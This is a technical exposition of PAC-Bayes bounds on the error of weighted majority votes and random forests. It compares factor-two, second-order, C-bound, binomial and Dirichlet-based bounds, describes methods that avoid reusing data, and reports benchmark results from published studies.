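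The third column is for a posterior with all its weight on one voter, which has the largest possible KL divergence, ln N. Such a vote is just that voter, so the factor of two is unnecessary, but the column gives an upper limit for every other set of weights. Multiplying the number of voters by 10,000 raises this limit by 0.013, and it would reach 0.50 only with more than 10²⁶ voters. With fewer than 4,000 voters, the KL divergence is always smaller than the constant term ln(2√m/δ). The VC bound is lower than the PAC-Bayes bound up to about 200 voters.

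The growth is slow because the Gibbs error is a weighted average of the voters' errors. If each voter's training error is close to its true error, then every weighted average of the training errors is close to the corresponding average of the true errors, so there are only N quantities to control, however many weightings there are. But a small shift of weight can change the majority vote's label on many inputs at once, and each weighting can produce its own pattern of mistakes. The VC bound has to account for all of these patterns.

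The logarithmic term can also be derived without PAC-Bayes theory. A union bound that allots δ/N to each of the N voters bounds all their true errors at once. Twice the weighted average of these bounds is at most 0.432 for 100 voters and 0.448 for a million, whatever the weights. These values are lower than the ceilings in the table because the union bound has no √m term. Using the KL divergence improves on the union bound when there are many voters and the weight is spread over a good part of them, as in the second column. When all the weight is on a single voter h, the KL divergence equals ln(1/P(h)), which is the penalty in a union bound that divides δ unequally among the voters.

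The KL divergence also works for infinitely many voters, where ln N has no meaning. For stumps on one input variable between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior over the cutoff, a posterior that is uniform over an interval of width 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6. The divergence grows without limit as the interval narrows, and it is infinite for a single cutoff. Seldin notes that, for this reason, the posterior must generally stay spread out when the prior is continuous.

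He compares VC theory to a buffet where customers pay at the entrance and then take whatever they like, and a PAC-Bayes bound to a restaurant where they pay on the way out for the dishes they took. The bill corresponds to the KL divergence, which is zero if the weights stay at the prior and larger if they pick out a few voters from a long list. If two voters have the same training error, sharing the weight between them instead of giving it all to one lowers the KL divergence without changing the Gibbs training error.

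### The vote's own training error is missing

The drawback is that the calculation doesn't use the vote's training error of 0.10. The bound of 0.433 is the sum of 0.40, which is twice the voters' average error, and a penalty of 0.033. If the training errors stay the same as m grows, only the penalty shrinks, so the PAC-Bayes bound can't go below 0.40, while the VC bound for a fixed number of voters approaches 0.10. Langford and Shawe-Taylor also saw this as the weakness of the simple bound, which "breaks down when the empirical error is large". Once the voters' average error reaches 0.25, the bound can't guarantee that the vote does better than random guessing on two balanced classes, and at 0.50 it is vacuous. Even for a vote that makes no errors, the bound is close to 1 if the voters are only slightly better than random guessing.

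Ignoring the vote's training error loosens the bound most when the vote was chosen with little or no selection. An equal-weight vote of all N fixed voters has a KL divergence of zero, but it is also fixed in advance, so the hold-out bound applies and gives 0.1075. If the data are used to select which of 1,000 fixed voters belong to an equal-weight vote, the union bound over all subsets gives 0.246, because it starts from the vote's training error of 0.10 and has no factor of two. PAC-Bayes gives about 0.434 if half of the voters are kept. The union bound loses this advantage at about 4,000 voters, and it does not cover votes with general weights.

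The average error also doesn't distinguish between votes of very different quality. In the earlier examples with three voters that each err 20% of the time, the vote errs 10.4% or 30% of the time, depending on how their mistakes overlap. The Gibbs error is 0.20 in both cases, so both votes get the same bound for the same m, δ and weights. To distinguish them, a bound has to include how often voters are wrong together, and later work improves on the factor of two by including this.

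When the individual voters are accurate, the loss is smaller. In *On PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Random Forests*, Lorenzen, Igel and Seldin (2018) found the factor-two bound often reasonably tight for forests, whose trees perform well and tend to make the same mistakes. But on Breiman's letter data, doubling the single trees' error gives 39.6% before any penalty is added, which is eleven times the forest's error.

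The problem gets worse if one chooses the weights by minimising the bound, since the Gibbs training error is lowest when the best single voter has all the weight. Only the KL divergence works against this. Seldin derives the weights that minimise a convenient relaxation of the bound, in which a parameter λ sets the balance between the two terms:

w_i proportional to P(h_i) · e^(−λ·m·(training error of h_i)).

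In the running example, the best λ is about 0.087 when the KL divergence is zero, and somewhat higher otherwise. At 0.087, a voter with 2,100 mistakes on the 10,000 examples gets about one six-thousandth of the weight of a voter with 2,000, even if its mistakes fall on examples that the other voters get right. This procedure lowers the bound by removing most of the voters from the vote, which also removes the chance for their errors to cancel.

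## Choosing the voters and the prior without reusing data

In the basic PAC-Bayes bound, the weights may depend on the m examples, but the voters and the prior may not. Growing a forest and then computing the bound on the same data breaks this condition, and the result can be badly wrong.

Suppose 10,000 examples have different inputs and labels decided by coin tosses, so every classifier has a true error of 0.50. A tree that keeps splitting until each leaf holds only one label makes no mistakes on the examples it grew from. With an average training error of 0 and equal weights, the formula gives a bound of 0.0017 on the error of the vote. Bagging makes the mistake harder to notice. Each tree is then grown from only about 63% of the examples and errs on half of the others, so its error on the full set is about 0.18. The formula then gives 0.40, which looks plausible but is still false. The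 proof fails because its first step assumes that a voter's number of mistakes has a binomial distribution around its true error, which is not the case for examples the tree has memorised.

Choosing the prior after seeing the data can similarly make the bound false. Out of a million fixed voters that all guess at random, the luckiest will have an error of about 0.476 on 10,000 examples. Putting the whole prior on that voter afterwards makes the KL divergence zero, and the formula then limits its true error to 0.496, although its true error is 0.5. A uniform prior over the million voters adds ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 to the numerator and raises the limit to 0.509.

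The four common ways to meet the condition differ in how many examples count towards the bound and in which classifier the bound covers.

### Stumps on a fixed grid

The simplest way is to choose voters that need no training. *Learning Stochastic Majority Votes by Minimizing a PAC-Bayes Generalization Bound* (Zantedeschi, Viallard and colleagues, 2021) uses decision stumps with ten evenly spaced cutoffs on every input variable. Bastian and colleagues do the same for their two-label datasets. The bound can then use all m examples, and it applies to the vote that people will actually use.

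Even here, the voters can easily end up depending on the data. Zantedeschi and colleagues first rescale each variable by its mean and standard deviation on the training set, so the cutoffs on the original scale depend slightly on the examples used to compute the bound. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover this, though the rescaling uses only two numbers per variable and no labels, so it is unlikely to change the results noticeably. Taking the ranges from the dataset's documentation, or from a few examples not used to compute the bound, avoids the problem.

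However, the stumps are weak, and the factor-two bound doubles their average error. A grid also covers useless variables as thoroughly as useful ones. Bastian and colleagues add that with many classes or input variables, a fixed set would have to be very large to represent the problem well, so they use trees for those datasets instead.

### Training on one half

Growing trees requires data, so one can grow them on half of the m examples and compute the bound on the other half. The trees are fixed given the first half, so the theorem applies with m/2 in place of m. The second half can still be used to choose the weights.

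In the running example this leaves 5,000 examples. If the average error stays at 0.20 and the weights are equal, the bound on the vote rises from 0.433 to 0.446. The increase is small because only the penalty depends on m. The drop in accuracy from growing the trees on half the data usually matters more.

The certificate covers only the vote whose trees were trained on the first half of the data. A forest retrained on all the data is a different classifier and has no certificate, even though it is probably at least as accurate.

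### Out-of-bag examples

Bagging can draw on all the data for training and still leave each tree with examples it was not trained on. When a tree's training set consists of m draws with replacement, a given example is missing from it with probability (1 − 1/m)^m, or about 37%. The missing examples, called out-of-bag examples, can serve as a test set for that tree. Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, credit Thiemann and co-authors with the general construction, which also works for cross-validation. Each voter gets its own split into training and validation examples, and the splits must not depend on the data. The prior is then a distribution over the trees' index numbers, which are fixed before any tree is trained.

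The validation sets overlap, and one tree's validation examples are another tree's training examples. This does no harm, because the proof averages over samples separately for each voter and never needs the voters to be independent of one another. Their sizes do matter. The proof multiplies each voter's relative entropy by its sample size, and combining the voters in one inequality requires the same multiplier for all of them. Only the smallest size is safe:

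Gibbs true error ≤ kl⁻¹(average out-of-bag error, [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n), where n is the size of the smallest out-of-bag set.

With 10,000 examples, an out-of-bag set contains 3,679 on average, and the smallest of 100 such sets contains about 3,600. The second argument of the inverse kl is then 7.78/3,600 = 0.0022, and if the average out-of-bag error is 0.20, the bound on the vote is 0.454. For the coin-toss labels, the out-of-bag error is 0.50 and the bound is above 1, as it should be.

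Some bounds also use the probability that two voters are wrong together. Estimating this for a pair of trees requires examples that neither tree trained on, which make up only 13.5% of the data (37% of 37%). A forest of 100 trees has 4,950 pairs, and the pair with the fewest such examples has about 1,250, an eighth of the data. Masegosa and colleagues suggest using smaller training sets, provided that the trees don't lose too much accuracy. With m/2 draws per tree instead of m, about 61% of the examples are out of bag for each tree and 37% for each pair.

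The certificate covers the complete forest, with any weights on the trees, and requires no held-out data. It differs from the out-of-bag error that software usually reports for a forest. In that calculation, only the trees that didn't train on an example vote on it, about 37 out of 100, so the voters change from one example to the next. The out-of-bag error is often a good estimate, but it doesn't measure the error of any single fixed classifier, so putting it into the hold-out bound doesn't give a valid guarantee.

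### Cross-bounding

Cross-bounding uses both halves of the data twice. One set of voters comes from the first half and is evaluated on the second, and another set comes from the second half and is evaluated on the first. Zantedeschi and colleagues adapted the idea to votes, with 100 trees per half. The proof applies the PAC-Bayes bound to each half with δ/2, so both bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and then averages them using the convexity of kl. For equal halves and Gibbs errors, the result is

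average true error ≤ kl⁻¹(average training error, [KL₁ + KL₂ + ln(8m/δ²)]/m),

where each training error comes from the half that did not produce the voters. In the running example the logarithm is 17.3, and doubling the result gives 0.448. Anyone implementing this should take the logarithm from Bastian and colleagues. The theorem in the 2021 paper has a smaller term, 12.9 in this example, which its own proof doesn't support. Using it would give 0.442.

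The formula bounds the average error of two classifiers, not the error of each one. If two votes have an average error of at most 0.10, one could have an error of 0.02 and the other 0.18. Anyone using only one of them can report its separate bound from the first step of the proof, which is valid at δ/2 with m/2 examples.

The two forests can be pooled into one vote of 200 trees under the factor-two bound. If each forest gets half the weight, the pooled forest's Gibbs error is exactly the average of the two Gibbs errors, so 0.448 also bounds the error of the pooled vote. The certificates of Zantedeschi and colleagues and of Bastian and colleagues bound the errors of whole votes without doubling, and the average of two such bounds is not guaranteed to bound the pooled vote's error. With two labels, the pooled vote can be wrong only where at least one of the two votes is wrong, so its error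 is at most twice their average error.

For the running example, with equal weights and the voters' average error held at 0.20, the four methods compare as follows:

| Source of the voters | Examples per voter in the bound | Bound | Classifier covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 10,000 | 0.433 | the vote |
| One half of the data | 5,000 | 0.446 | the vote trained on that half |
| Bagging, 100 trees | at least 3,600 | 0.454 | the whole forest |
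| Cross-bounding | 5,000 | 0.448 | the two votes on average, or the pooled vote |

The differences are so small that the accuracy of the voters will usually determine which method gives the lowest bound. Out-of-bag trees have an advantage here because each is trained on about 6,300 different examples, while a tree grown on one half of the data is trained on at most 5,000.

### The random-forest study of 2018

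Lorenzen and colleagues tested out-of-bag bounds on 14 two-label datasets with 208 to 45,222 examples. They grew 100 to 1,000 trees per dataset, depending on its size, and grew each tree until all its leaves were pure. The trees had equal weights and could split on any input variable. They used half of each dataset only to measure the final error. In one setting, they trained the forest on all of the other half. In the other, they trained it on a quarter of the dataset and kept a quarter as a validation set, which allowed them to bound the finished vote directly, as a single classifier.

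| Dataset | Out-of-bag bound | Test error of that forest | Validation-set bound | Test error of the smaller-data forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.428 | 0.152 | 0.169 | 0.154 |
| Letters D and O | 0.216 | 0.045 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| Mushroom | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.627 | 0.088 | 0.221 | 0.142 |
| Sonar | above 1 | 0.221 | 0.510 | 0.250 |

Among the out-of-bag bounds, the factor-two bound was the lowest on all 14 datasets. It was non-vacuous on 11 of them and below 0.50 on six. Two bounds that account for the trees' shared errors did worse, partly because they had to rely on the small overlaps between out-of-bag sets and partly because the individual trees were already accurate.

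The validation-set bound was lower still on every dataset, and below 0.50 on 12. It came from the PAC-Bayes formula for a single voter, so the plain hold-out bound would have been slightly lower again. But the forests trained on less data had a higher test error on 11 datasets and a lower one on only one. A later section considers when a hold-out set is worth the loss of accuracy.

The study also tested weights chosen by minimising a relaxed form of the factor-two bound on the out-of-bag examples, which the theorem permits. This lowered the bounds but put most of the weight on a few trees, and the test error on Adult rose from 0.152 to 0.170.

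### Learning the prior

The prior can also be learned from data, provided that the bound is computed on other data. In 2007, Ambroladze and co-authors proposed learning the prior from one part of the sample and computing the bound on the rest. They found that this doesn't always improve the bound.

A learned prior may not help when the vote is over a moderate number of fixed voters. With 1,000 voters and a uniform prior, the KL divergence is at most 6.9, so with 10,000 examples the second argument of the inverse kl is at most 0.0015. Using half the examples to learn the prior raises it to at least 0.0016, even if the learned prior reduces the divergence to zero. The break-even point is at about 2,000 voters. A learned prior can help more when the distribution is over whole vectors of weights, because the divergence then grows with the number of voters. The theorem of Bastian and colleagues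 allows such a prior, since the half of the examples that supplies the voters can also supply the prior.

Updating the prior several times makes the loss of data worse. If the posterior from each batch becomes the prior for the next, the final bound depends only on the size of the last batch. A prior learned from 100 examples is then treated like one learned from 50,000. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, solved this by splitting the error of the posterior Q into two parts:

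error(Q) = [error(Q) − γ · error(P)] + γ · error(P).

Here P is the prior learned from the first batch, and γ is a number such as ½, chosen without the second batch. P is also a posterior relative to an earlier prior chosen without data, so the bound on error(P) can use all the examples, including those that shaped P. Only the bound on the difference in brackets needs fresh examples. This difference varies less than the error if P and Q make similar mistakes, but Seldin warns that the basic kl bound can't exploit this, so the method needs a bound that is sensitive to variance. error(P) can then be split in the same way, and so on back to the first prior.

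On MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, a prior chosen without data gave a bound of 0.457, and a prior learned from half the data gave 0.408. Eight recursive steps gave a bound of 0.158, with a test error of 0.097. Much of the gain comes from bounding a difference instead of the error. An older method that also bounds a difference, but splits the data only once, reached 0.192, while the recursive method with only two steps reached 0.321.

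These bounds are for randomised neural networks, and there seems to be no published application to majority votes. The theorem allows one, because the Gibbs error of a set of voters can replace the network's error, and doubling the bound on the Gibbs error then bounds the vote's error. But the recursion has to start from a prior chosen before seeing the data. This is possible with fixed stumps. For trees grown from the data, the prior would have to cover every tree that might have grown, and the first KL divergence could be very large.

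### Checking a reported certificate

Some bounds require more than independent voters. Leblanc and Germain have a version of theirs that estimates from the data how the wrong votes are distributed, and it holds only if the vote itself was fixed in advance. To let the data choose the weights, they replace these estimates with limits that hold for every vote. So the first thing to look up is what the theorem requires to be fixed. After that, five checks catch most errors:

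1. No example in the bound may have influenced the voters, the prior or the scaling of the inputs.
2. The training error must be the one in the theorem. For an out-of-bag PAC-Bayes bound, this is the weighted average of the trees' own out-of-bag errors, not the out-of-bag error of the forest.
3. The sample size must match the split: the size of the evaluation half, the smallest out-of-bag set or, for joint errors, the smallest overlap between two sets.
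4. If someone tried 20 forests with different settings and reported the lowest bound, each bound needs δ/20.
5. The classifier in use must be the one the certificate covers. Retraining on all the data, pooling two votes or keeping only the better one can each change the answer.

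## Tightening the bound with the voters' shared errors

The factor-two bound starts from the voters' average error, which is the same whether their mistakes fall on the same examples or on different ones. Germain and colleagues tested how well this average predicts the accuracy of a vote. They ran AdaBoost with decision stumps for 100 rounds on half of each of several two-label datasets and measured the errors on the other half after every fifth round. The vote was almost always more accurate than the Gibbs classifier, whose error is the voters' average error, but the two errors showed no clear correlation. The C-bound, which also takes into account how often the voters disagree, had an almost linear relation to the vote's error.

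### Joint error and disagreement

For a given example, let W be the share of the voting weight on wrong labels. The vote can be wrong only if W is at least ½. The Gibbs error is the average of W over all examples. If we draw two voters independently from the posterior, possibly the same one twice, both are wrong on the given example with probability W². The joint error, which Masegosa and colleagues call the tandem loss, is therefore the average of W².

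With two labels, two voters disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, which has probability 2W(1 − W). Since W² = W − W(1 − W), averaging over the examples gives

Gibbs error = joint error + ½ × disagreement.

The joint error differs between the two earlier cases in which three voters each err 20% of the time. It is 0.093 if they err independently and 0.133 if exactly two are wrong whenever any of them is. The disagreement is 0.213 in the first case and 0.133 in the second.

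With more than two labels, two wrong voters can disagree, so the identity fails. The joint error is still the average of W², so bounds that use only the joint error and the Gibbs error remain valid.

### The second-order bound and the C-bound

Whenever W is at least ½, 4W² is at least 1. The vote's error therefore can't exceed the average of 4W²:

true error of the vote ≤ 4 × joint error.

This is the second-order bound of Masegosa and colleagues. For the three voters, it is 0.37 if they err independently and 0.53 if their mistakes come in pairs. The factor-two bound is 0.40 in both cases.

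From here on, the voters in the running example, whose Gibbs error is 0.20, also have a joint error of 0.07, so their disagreement is 0.26. If these were the true values, the factor-two bound would be 0.40 and the second-order bound 0.28.

Subtracting a constant before squaring can lower the bound further. Take any number μ below ½. If W is at least ½, then (W − μ)² is at least (½ − μ)², so

true error of the vote ≤ (joint error − 2μ × Gibbs error + μ²) / (½ − μ)².

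Setting μ = 0 gives the second-order bound again. In the running example the best choice is μ = 0.1, and the bound is 0.04/0.16 = 0.25. Putting the best μ into the formula in general gives the C-bound, which requires a Gibbs error below ½:

true error of the vote ≤ (joint error − Gibbs error²) / (joint error − Gibbs error + ¼).

The numerator is the variance of W. The underlying result is the Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality, which limits how often a quantity with a given variance can lie far above its average. Lacasse, Germain and co-authors applied it to PAC-Bayes bounds for votes in 2006, and Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms*, trace the bound itself to Breiman's work on random forests. With two labels, an equivalent form is

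1 − (1 − 2 × Gibbs error)² / (1 − 2 × disagreement).

No bound that uses only the Gibbs error and the joint error can be lower than 0.25 here. Suppose that voters with half of the total weight are wrong on each of a quarter of the inputs, and voters with a tenth of the weight are wrong on each of the rest. The Gibbs error is then 0.20 and the joint error 0.07, and if ties count as mistakes, the vote errs on 25% of the inputs. Germain and colleagues prove that such a worst case exists whenever the C-bound is no higher than the factor-two bound. But a vote that errs on 10% of the inputs can have the same Gibbs and joint errors, so part of the gap between the bound and the vote's actual error remains.

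The C-bound improves most on the others when W varies little. If three voters each err on a different third of the inputs, W is one third on every input, so its variance is zero. The C-bound is then 0, which is the vote's actual error, while the second-order bound is 0.44. For 1,000 independent voters that each err 40% of the time, the factor-two bound is 0.80, the second-order bound is 0.64 and the C-bound is 0.02. But voters trained on the same data are seldom close to independent.

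### When the second-order bounds are lower

With two labels and a Gibbs error below ½, the order of the three bounds depends on whether the disagreement exceeds the Gibbs error. If it does, the C-bound is the lowest and the factor-two bound the highest. This is the case in the running example, where the disagreement is 0.26 and the Gibbs error is 0.20. If the disagreement is smaller, the factor-two bound is the lowest and the second-order bound the highest. If the disagreement equals the Gibbs error, all three bounds are equal. If the joint error in the example were 0.14 instead of 0.07, the disagreement would be only 0.12, and the bounds would be 0.40 (factor two), 0.53 (C-bound) and 0.56 (second order).

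For more than two labels, the second-order bound is tighter than the factor-two bound only when the joint error is below half the Gibbs error. The joint error can't exceed the Gibbs error, so the second-order bound is at most twice the factor-two bound. It reaches that maximum when all voters are identical.

### The cost of estimating pairs

These inequalities concern true errors, which have to be bounded from data. For the joint error, one can treat every pair of voters as a single voter that is wrong when both its members are. The prior and posterior over pairs are the products P × P and Q × Q, and the KL divergence between them is 2·KL(Q‖P). The PAC-Bayes theorem then gives

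joint true error ≤ kl⁻¹(joint training error, [2·KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)]/m),

and multiplying by four bounds the vote's error.

The C-bound needs limits on two quantities, each holding with probability at least 1 − δ/2. An upper limit on the Gibbs error and a lower limit on the disagreement can be put into the two-label form, but they make both the numerator and the denominator of its fraction pessimistic, so the result can be much higher than the C-bound for the true values. Wu, Masegosa and colleagues avoid this in *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2021) by keeping the formula with μ, which has no estimated quantity in its denominator. If U is the upper limit on the joint error and L the lower limit on the Gibbs error, the best μ is (L/2 − U)/(½ − L). If this μ is negative, L has to be an upper limit on the Gibbs error instead. The data may determine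 μ without loosening the bound, because the inequality holds for every μ at once.

For voters fixed in advance, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the running example gives:

| Bound on the vote's error | True errors known | Estimated, KL = 0 | Estimated, KL = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor two | 0.40 | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Second order | 0.28 | 0.323 | 0.346 |
| C-bound from Gibbs error and disagreement | 0.25 | 0.381 | 0.419 |
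| C-bound in the form with μ | 0.25 | 0.322 | 0.347 |

Estimating the C-bound from data removes nearly all of its advantage over the simpler second-order bound. The form with μ requires bounding two quantities, and these pessimistic estimates lower the best μ from 0.1 to 0.03 when the KL divergence is zero and to 0.01 when it is 5. With μ this small, the formula is almost the same as the second-order bound.

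Out-of-bag examples make the estimates less precise. When the trees have equal weights and the smallest overlap between two trees' out-of-bag sets is about 1,250 examples, the second-order bound is 0.403 and the out-of-bag version of the factor-two bound is 0.454.

With two labels, one can also write the second-order bound as 4 × Gibbs error − 2 × disagreement and estimate the disagreement from unlabelled examples. This seldom helps, because the disagreement is useful only when it is large, and large probabilities take more examples than small ones to estimate to the same absolute accuracy. As a rule of thumb, Masegosa and colleagues expect an advantage only if the number of unlabelled examples exceeds the square of the number of labelled ones, which means more than 100 million unlabelled examples for 10,000 labelled ones.

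### The binomial bound

Instead of drawing two voters, one can draw r and bound the vote's error using the probability that at least half of them are wrong. Whenever the vote errs, W is at least ½, so at least half of the drawn voters are wrong with probability at least ½. The vote's error is therefore at most twice the overall probability that at least half are wrong. Bastian and colleagues attribute this binomial bound to Shawe-Taylor and Hardoon (2009) and to Lacasse and co-authors (2010). Setting r = 1 gives the factor-two bound, and as r grows, the bound approaches twice the vote's own error (leaving ties aside).

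The KL divergence between the distributions over groups of r voters is r·KL(Q‖P), so each draw adds to the penalty. To see the effect, suppose that 72% of the weight is wrong on a tenth of the examples and 14% on the rest. This matches the running example's training errors, including the vote's error of 0.10. With a KL divergence of 5:

| Voters drawn | True probabilities known | Estimated from 10,000 examples |
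|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.442 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.309 |
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.265 |
| 101 | 0.20 | 0.444 |

With 101 draws, the inequality itself is twice as good as the factor-two bound, but the certificate is slightly worse. Eleven draws work well here. One has to fix the number of draws before seeing the examples, or divide δ among the numbers tried. The method also needs examples that none of the drawn voters trained on. With ordinary bagging, only about 5% of the examples are out-of-bag for all of three different trees, and out of 10,000 examples, usually none are out-of-bag for all of eleven. The binomial bound is therefore practical only for voters fixed in advance or trained on separate data.

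### Random forests in 2020

Masegosa and colleagues compared the bounds on 17 datasets, seven of which had two labels. The datasets ranged from about 3,000 to 70,000 examples. They set aside 20% of each dataset for testing and trained 100 bagged trees on the rest, splitting each tree until every leaf was pure. They computed the bounds from the out-of-bag examples, with a uniform prior and δ = 0.05, and averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

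With equal weights, the measured joint error was below half the Gibbs error on 12 datasets, so the second-order bound would have been lower than the factor-two bound there if the measured values had been the true ones. Once the bounds allowed for estimation error, the second-order bound was lower on only five datasets and higher on 11, and both were above 1 on the remaining one. On the letter-recognition data, for example, four times the measured joint error was 0.360 and twice the Gibbs error was 0.373. But the smallest overlap between out-of-bag sets had 2,032 examples, while the smallest out-of-bag set had 5,786, so the joint error needed a larger allowance for estimation error. The second-order bound was therefore 0.466 and the factor-two bound 0.415.

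The C-bound was even more fragile. On the Splice dataset, the measured errors give a C-bound of 0.15, but the smallest overlap contained only 293 examples, and the certificate computed from limits on the joint error and the Gibbs error was above 1. Two versions based on the disagreement gave 0.55 and 0.48, and the second-order bound was 0.44. The forest's test error was 0.03.

The authors then chose the weights by minimising each bound. For the second-order bound, they used a relaxation that is easier to differentiate:

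4 × [joint training error/(1 − λ/2) + (2·KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ))/(λ(1 − λ/2)m)].

The relaxation holds for all λ between 0 and 2 at once. The procedure alternates between setting λ to its best value, which has a closed-form formula, and taking gradient steps on the weights. The inverse kl then gives the final certificate. If all joint errors are measured on the same examples, the relaxation is convex in the weights for a fixed λ. With out-of-bag overlaps it may not be convex, so the procedure may find only a local minimum. The certificate is still valid, because the theorem holds for all weights.

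| Dataset | Test error, equal weights | Factor-two bound, equal weights | Second-order bound, equal weights | Test error after minimising factor two | Test error after minimising second order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.169 | 0.452 | 0.579 | 0.191 | 0.170 |
| Letter | 0.036 | 0.415 | 0.466 | 0.150 | 0.038 |
| MNIST | 0.031 | 0.396 | 0.359 | 0.160 | 0.032 |
| Sensorless | 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
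| Splice | 0.030 | 0.454 | 0.437 | 0.113 | 0.030 |

Minimising the factor-two bound put nearly all the weight on a few trees and raised the test error on every dataset except Mushroom, where it stayed at zero. Minimising the second-order bound kept the weight spread over many trees and barely changed the test error. The results differ because the factor-two bound penalises a tree for every mistake, while the second-order bound penalises it for mistakes it shares with the trees already carrying weight. Under the second-order bound, a less accurate tree can therefore keep its weight if it errs on other examples.

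Growing each tree from half as many draws enlarges the overlaps. This lowered the second-order bound on 13 of the 16 datasets where it was non-vacuous. On Splice, the bound fell from 0.437 to 0.358, while the test error rose from 0.030 to 0.034. On Letter and MNIST, the overlaps were already large enough, and the bound rose because the individual trees became less accurate.

### Minimising the Chebyshev–Cantelli bounds

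Wu and colleagues repeated the forest experiment in 2021 on 16 of these datasets, with ten repetitions, and minimised two bounds with a free μ. The first is the C-bound form in the table for the running example. The second applies a new inequality, PAC-Bayes-Bennett, directly to the average of (W − μ)². This can help when the pairwise losses have a small variance, but the second bound requires searching a grid of parameters and taking a union bound over it.

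The first version had a lower certificate than the second-order bound on only four datasets, and the differences were small. On Adult, it gave 0.551 instead of 0.570. The second version had a higher certificate on all 16 datasets, mainly because of the union bound, although its weights often gave slightly more accurate votes. On MNIST, its certificate was 0.385 and its test error 0.0317, compared with 0.354 and 0.0323 for the second-order bound. The factor-two bound, once minimised, was the lowest on 14 of the 16 datasets, but its vote was again much less accurate and misclassified 16% of the test examples on MNIST.

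Equal weights were already hard to beat for these forests, whose trees are similar in quality. The choice of weights mattered more in the second experiment, which combined seven classifiers of different kinds: three nearest-neighbour classifiers, a decision tree, logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis and naive Bayes. On the Letter dataset, Wu and colleagues report a test error of 0.069 for equal weights, 0.067 after minimising the factor-two bound and 0.054 after minimising the second-order bound. Minimising the factor-two bound gave almost the same result as picking the best single classifier. Minimising that bound also produced the lowest certificate on all 17 datasets, but minimising the second-order bound gave a lower test error on 13 of them.

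Earlier algorithms such as MinCq and CB-Boost minimised the C-bound's value on the training examples, without the penalty for estimation. In a 2021 paper, Viallard and colleagues used gradient descent to minimise three versions of the bound that include this penalty. The first bounds the Gibbs error and the disagreement separately with the square-root formula, and the second does so with the inverse kl. The third bounds the joint error and the disagreement together and takes the worst pair of values compatible with the data. Each version includes a term that pushes the Gibbs error's upper limit, or in the third version its training value, below ½, because the C-bound doesn't apply above that point.

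The experiment used 16 two-label datasets. In each, half of the training data served to grow 100 trees and the other half to choose the weights and compute the bound. The averages over the datasets were:

| Bound minimised | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Factor two | 0.083 | 0.313 |
| Second order | 0.059 | 0.393 |
| C-bound, square-root formula | 0.062 | 0.526 |
| C-bound, separate inverse kl | 0.065 | 0.434 |
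| C-bound, joint estimate | 0.059 | 0.378 |

CB-Boost came close, with a test error of 0.061 and a certificate of 0.405, but MinCq's average certificate was 0.925. That figure is high partly because MinCq was too slow for the large datasets and was trained on 400 examples there.

The second-order certificate was lower than the joint C-bound's on 12 of the 16 datasets and equal on one, although the C-bound had better averages. On the other three, the second-order certificate was clearly higher, and on one of them it reached 1.19, whereas the C-bound never exceeds 1. Minimising the factor-two bound gave the lowest certificate on 11 datasets but often made the vote much less accurate. On a tic-tac-toe dataset, the certificate was 0.511 instead of 0.580, but the test error was 0.152 instead of 0.058. On the MNIST digits 4 and 9, both were worse, with a certificate of 0.148 instead of 0.106 and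 a test error of 0.063 instead of 0.016.

The final certificate can use a different bound from the one used to choose the weights. The factor-two and second-order bounds both hold for all weights at once, so one can choose the weights by minimising the second-order bound, compute both bounds for those weights with δ/2 each, and report the lower one. In the running example with equal weights, using δ/2 instead of δ raises the factor-two bound only from 0.433 to 0.435.

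## Bounding whole votes instead of single voters

The factor-two, second-order and binomial bounds and the C-bound all use voters drawn at random from the vote, not the vote's own training error. Zantedeschi and colleagues showed that training with such bounds can produce a poor vote. They used two-moons, an artificial dataset in which each class is a half-circle of points, and decision stumps as voters, which can be weighted to separate the classes without error. Minimising the factor-two bound, the second-order bound or the C-bound put the weight on too few stumps to separate the classes. Minimising the binomial bound with 100 draws produced a good vote, but the bound on its error was loose.

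They therefore proposed drawing whole votes. The prior P and the posterior Q become distributions over weight vectors w = (w₁, …, w_N), and each vector defines one vote. The PAC-Bayes proof only needs classifiers that don't depend on the m examples, and a vote with fixed voters and fixed weights is such a classifier. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q over weight vectors therefore satisfies

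average true error of the votes ≤ kl⁻¹(average training error of the votes, [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)]/m).

Both averages are over votes drawn from Q. The bound covers the stochastic majority vote, which draws a new weight vector for every prediction. In the running example, an average training error of 0.10 gives a bound of 0.113 if the KL divergence is zero, compared with 0.433 for the factor-two bound. But the KL divergence now compares distributions over N-dimensional vectors and can be far larger than ln N.

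### Dirichlet distributions

To use this theorem, one needs a family of distributions over non-negative weights that sum to 1. Zantedeschi and her co-authors chose the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter α_j for each voter and a density proportional to

w₁^(α₁−1) · w₂^(α₂−1) · … · w_N^(α_N−1).

The mean weight of voter j is α_j/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the parameters. When all parameters are 1, every weight vector is equally likely. Multiplying all the parameters by the same factor greater than 1 keeps the drawn weights closer to their means.

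The Dirichlet distribution has an aggregation property: if two voters' weights are added together, the new set of weights also has a Dirichlet distribution, and the parameter of the sum is the sum of the two parameters. For a given example, one can merge all the wrong voters into one group and all the right voters into another. Let s be the sum of the wrong voters' parameters and r the sum of the right voters' parameters. The total weight W on wrong labels then has a beta distribution, which is a Dirichlet distribution with two parameters, and

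probability that a drawn vote errs = P(W ≥ ½) = I_½(r, s).

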